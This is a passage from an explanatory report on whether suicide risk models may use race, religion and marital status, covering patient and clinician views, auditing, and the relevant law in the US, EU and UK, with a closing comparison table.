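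Thirteen participants feared that being contacted could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen, including one from the first group, feared coercive or inappropriate treatment or legal trouble. Some of them had already been through an involuntary admission or a police check at home. One participant thought that fear of hospitalisation might lead patients to withhold information, which would make the model less accurate for those with the most reason to be afraid.

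These interviews are limited evidence about sensitive variables. The interviewers gave diagnoses, medications and earlier attempts as examples of predictors, and people who approve of using those may not approve of using race or religion. Only two of the 62 participants were Black. At the two health systems already using a model, clinicians deliberately did not mention it to patients. If such a model used race, not mentioning it would go against GUIDE's recommendation to tell patients.

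In *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, clinicians generally accepted suicide risk models if they trusted their accuracy and found them useful. Young patients and their carers wanted data protection and informed consent. These conditions could conflict if clinicians want a sensitive variable such as race included for accuracy, since patients might refuse to let it be used.

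Less is known about what patients think of race as a predictor. Manski knew of no research on how many Americans object to it, and the GUIDE panel knew of no direct evidence that it damages trust, though both thought the concern understandable. Some doctors dislike using race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internist describes dreading having to enter a patient's race as "Black, White, or other" in a heart disease calculator. A suicide model takes race from the patient's record, so nobody has to enter it during the visit, and the patient has no occasion to object.

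Researchers who build suicide models have put more emphasis on auditing. Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist who worked on the 2021 audit, told Psychiatric News that anyone using such tools is obliged to check them for racial bias. Yates Coley, who led the audit, said health systems should pause before introducing a model that performs badly for some groups.

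## What does the law allow?

The law generally lets a hospital use race, religion and marital status to audit a suicide risk model, but using race as a predictor is legally risky. US health care law protects religion and marital status less than race, and the rules differ in Europe. Legislators wrote most of these laws without risk scores in mind, so it is often unclear how they apply to a suicide risk model.

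### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. A model that adds points for being White does this explicitly, whatever its developers' motives. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without adequate justification. A model that leaves out race but misses far more suicides among Black patients than among White patients could be an example. The equivalent terms in European and British law are direct and indirect discrimination.

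In a typical disparate-impact case, the person complaining first shows that an institution's rule causes unequal harm. The institution can answer that it needs the rule for a legitimate purpose. It may still lose if another rule would serve that purpose about as well and cause less unequal harm.

This can leave a developer facing legal risk whether or not the model includes race. In the colorectal cancer study by Khor and colleagues, adding race and ethnicity made the model miss fewer recurrences among Hispanic patients but more among White patients. If a hospital used the model without race, a Hispanic patient whose recurrence was missed could allege disparate impact and cite the model with race as the better alternative. If the hospital used the model with race, a White patient whose recurrence was missed could allege disparate treatment.

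The US Supreme Court faced a similar conflict over jobs in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. But the court still allowed employers to consider how to make a test fair to all races when designing it.

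If courts reasoned the same way about risk models, a hospital would face less legal risk by adding better predictors or lowering the threshold for everyone than by lowering it for one racial group. Separate models for each race would carry the same risk as separate thresholds. Reweighing the training data is harder to classify, because the developer uses patients' race to fit the model but not to score anyone.

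When a government body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and narrowly tailored means. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied the same standard to a private university that took federal money. Preventing suicide is surely a compelling purpose. Narrow tailoring would be harder to prove, because the few direct tests suggest that race adds little to a model that already includes a detailed clinical history.

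### The Section 1557 rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, bars discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every US hospital. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI systems that support clinical decisions. The rule would cover a suicide model that picks patients for outreach, but not billing software.

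The rule, 45 CFR 92.210 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), contains a general ban on discrimination and gives hospitals two duties. They must make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the two duties in May 2025.

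The rule therefore allows race in a model, but HHS calls it "highly suspect" as an input. Age is more likely to have a clinical purpose, and a hospital that uses age may only need to show that purpose.

Most suicide models would trigger these duties even if they left out race, because they use age and sex. Psychiatric diagnoses probably trigger them too, since many mental illnesses count as disabilities in US law. Once triggered, the duty to reduce risk covers discrimination "resulting from the tool's use", not only discrimination through the variable that triggered it.

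HHS is less strict about tools that measure race indirectly, through a proxy, and does not expect hospitals to find them all. But discrimination through a proxy is still illegal, and HHS advises caution with tools known to contain one. A hospital would find it hard to overlook the proxy that Kessler and colleagues used, which was the percentage of White residents in a patient's neighbourhood.

HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health organisations, explains what "reasonable" can mean. HHS would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It would also consider whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools and whether it used them as their developers intended. To reduce risk, the hospital could audit a tool in real use, train staff, let them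 override its decisions, or tell patients about it, though none of these steps is compulsory.

The letter's main example is the kidney equation with a race term. A hospital that keeps using it must try to ensure that no patient entered as Black misses a referral they would have got if entered as non-Black. If a hospital applied that standard to a model like the first version of REACH VET, it would have to offer outreach to any non-White patient who missed the list only because of the race terms, which would leave little reason to include those terms.

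One commenter on the rule asked for a safe harbour for hospitals that use a tool as intended, and another wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable instead of users. HHS rejected both, so a hospital can't defend itself by blaming the vendor. HHS also declined to make hospitals tell patients which tools they use, although it considers this good practice. The GUIDE panel's advice to tell patients when a model uses race therefore goes further than the rule.

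In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 regulation only where it extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The ruling left its provision on decision tools in place. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

The rule does not cover REACH VET. It applies to programmes that HHS runs or funds and to the state and federal insurance exchanges, and the VA is a separate department from HHS. But because the VA is part of the federal government, it must meet the constitutional test of strict scrutiny if it classifies patients by race.

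### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in all federally funded programmes. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also barred practices with discriminatory effects. In July 2026, HHS removed that part of its regulations, after President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability and the Department of Justice (2025) issued a similar rule.

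HHS argues that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, and that the old provisions encouraged institutions to balance their numbers by race to avoid trouble with regulators. In *Ricci*, fear of a disparate-impact claim did lead a city to act on race. Critics answer that much discrimination is unintended. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* quotes one of the organisation's lawyers on barriers that "may appear neutral on paper but result in real-world harm". The spending algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined is an example, since it disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

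LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) lists the provisions HHS deleted. One barred criteria and methods that have the effect of discriminating by race. Another let an institution give race special consideration in order to reach groups its programme was not serving adequately. A hospital that set a lower threshold for Black patients after a bad audit might have relied on the second provision, but can no longer do so.

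Patients could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI even before the change, because the Supreme Court had ruled out such suits in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Only the government could enforce the disparate-impact provisions against a hospital, and HHS has now given up that power.

Some duty to check for unequal effects remains. LeadingAge notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so it does not affect the separate rules on sex, age and disability. The Section 1557 duties on decision tools also remain. But Section 1557 takes many of its specific prohibitions on race discrimination from the Title VI regulations, so the deletion probably narrows what counts as race discrimination under Section 1557 too. Hospitals must still identify tools that use race, but it is doubtful whether they must correct a model that merely works worse for Black patients.

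HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that discrimination is intentional only if the decision-maker acts at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely despite knowing about it. A hospital might therefore not be discriminating intentionally if it keeps a model for its overall accuracy, even if it knows that the model misses most suicides among Black patients.

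Developers therefore face less of a legal dilemma than before. Under federal law, leaving race out of a model is now the safer choice, even if the model then works less well for some groups. Hospitals also have less legal reason to check for such gaps, because an audit could produce evidence against them.

Auditing by race remains lawful because comparing results across groups does not change anyone's score. HHS stated in 2024 that hospitals may use tools to identify and address health disparities as long as they don't discriminate. It suggested that outreach programmes could select people by social circumstances instead of race. The practical obstacle to auditing is a lack of data, and Medicare has added to it by no longer collecting race on its form for new dialysis patients.

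### Religion, marital status and state law

Neither Section 1557 nor Title VI covers religion or marital status as such, so a private hospital that added points to a patient's risk score for having no religion would usually not violate either law. Other federal laws partly protect against religious discrimination. The statute governing federal mental health block grants bars it in the programmes they fund, and the First Amendment limits what public hospitals and the VA can do. Title VI can also apply if a hospital treats members of a religion differently because of their ancestry.

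The Section 1557 regulation restricts the use of marital status only where it involves sex discrimination. Section 92.208 bars hospitals from applying a rule about marital status differently to men and women when deciding who gets access to a programme. A model may therefore give extra points to all divorced patients, but it is risky to give them only to divorced men, as the first version of REACH VET appears to have done. If a hospital covered by the regulation used such a model to allocate outreach, a divorced woman who was not offered it could have a plausible complaint, even if divorce predicted suicide only among men.

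Some states go further than federal law. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bars businesses from discriminating by race, religion or marital status, though plaintiffs generally have to prove intent. Section 11135 of California's Government Code covers the same three characteristics in state-funded programmes, and it applies to discriminatory effects even when they are unintended. New York's Human Rights Law bars discrimination by race, creed or marital status in places open to the public, including hospitals and clinics. A model that is lawful in one state could therefore be challenged in another. State laws like these do not bind the VA.

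### The lawsuit over kidney scores

A proposed class action over kidney transplants tests who is responsible for a race-based adjustment in a medical formula. According to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*, the plaintiffs accuse the United Network for Organ Sharing, a non-profit that has run the US transplant system, of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use a flawed adjustment for race when measuring kidney function. The organisation has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function scores.

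That defence is about who chose the adjustment and doesn't address whether it was fair. The transplant network banned race-based calculations in 2022, which shows that it could regulate them but doesn't show that it broke the law by not acting sooner. The end of disparate-impact liability would not necessarily defeat a claim like this, because the equation used race explicitly.

A company that sold a suicide model with an optional race field could similarly defend itself by saying that the hospital chose to fill in the field. The hospital would find it harder to blame the company, because the Section 1557 rule makes the hospital responsible for the tools it uses.

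### The European Union

European law regulates the use of personal data as well as the decisions based on it. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data, or data that reveals racial or ethnic origin or religious beliefs, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers medical diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, if the law provides for it and the people handling the data have a duty of secrecy.

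A hospital that relies on the health care exception must still limit itself to data necessary for its purpose. Religion would be hard to defend as a predictor under this rule because the evidence for including it is weak.

Marital status can reveal a person's sexual orientation, which is on the Article 9 list even though marital status is not. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data naming a person's spouse or partner can count as data on sexual orientation. An entry of only "divorced" reveals less because it doesn't name the former spouse.

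Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A suicide score that staff followed almost automatically could therefore fall under Article 22. The hospital would then need explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest, to use any Article 9 data in the score. Article 9 covers diagnoses as well as race, so removing race would not remove this requirement if the model still used diagnoses.

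Permission to process data does not make the resulting decision lawful. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality covers health care and bans both direct and indirect discrimination. It allows indirect discrimination to be justified but provides no general justification for direct discrimination. A developer in Europe therefore still risks direct discrimination by including race in a model and indirect discrimination by leaving it out. The corresponding EU directive on religion covers employment but not health care, although national laws can go further.

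Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act explicitly permits the provider of a high-risk AI system to process data covered by Article 9 of the GDPR if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A provider could use race to check whether a model's sensitivity differs between racial groups, but this permission would not let it keep race as a predictor.

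A suicide model sold as medical software would usually be high-risk, because EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. But the "provider" is normally the developer, so a hospital that buys the model would have to rely on one of the GDPR's exceptions for its own audit.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the main requirements for high-risk systems apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed extending the permission for bias checks to organisations that use AI systems, including hospitals, and to systems that are not high-risk. Which dates and permissions apply depends on whether the proposal became law, and in what form.

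### The United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, lists race, religion or belief, and marriage and civil partnership among its protected characteristics. Section 29 bars discrimination in services, including health care, but section 28 excludes marriage and civil partnership from that part of the Act. The protection for marriage and civil partnership therefore applies at work but not when someone receives health care. It also covers only people who are married or in a civil partnership, not those who are single, divorced or widowed.

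A hospital can therefore use marital status as a predictor unless this indirectly disadvantages a group that the Act does protect in services. For example, gay patients might be more likely to receive points for never having married. Even then, the hospital could defend the points as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

That defence does not apply to direct discrimination by race or religion. If a race term kept Black patients off an outreach list, the hospital could not justify their exclusion by citing the model's accuracy. Section 158 allows proportionate "positive action" for groups with a disadvantage or particular needs, which might cover extra outreach or even a lower threshold. US hospitals lost a comparable provision in July 2026.

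Public bodies, including National Health Service hospitals, must also have due regard to equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A public hospital that never checked its suicide model for such bias could face the same criticism.

British data protection law makes such audits easier. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on race and religion to monitor equality between groups, but not to make decisions about a particular person. A hospital that wanted to use the same data to score patients would need another legal basis, such as the one for health care.

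### The three variables compared

| Variable and use | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, prediction | Risky: strict scrutiny may apply, and Section 1557 requires efforts to reduce discrimination | Needs a GDPR exception; the race directive bans less favourable treatment in health care | Unlawful if it leads to less favourable treatment, with some room for positive action |
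| Race, audit | Lawful | Lawful with a GDPR exception or, for providers of high-risk AI, under the AI Act's conditions | Lawful for equality monitoring; public bodies may breach their equality duty if they never check |
| Religion, prediction | Outside Section 1557; some states, grant conditions and the Constitution impose limits | Needs a GDPR exception and proof of necessity; national discrimination law varies | Same as race |
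| Religion, audit | Generally lawful | Same as race | Same as race |
| Marital status, prediction | Generally lawful under federal law if the rule is the same for men and women; some states ban discrimination | Ordinary data rules apply unless the entry reveals sexual orientation; national discrimination law varies | Generally lawful unless it causes unjustified indirect discrimination |
| Marital status, audit | Generally lawful | Lawful under ordinary data rules | Lawful under ordinary data rules |
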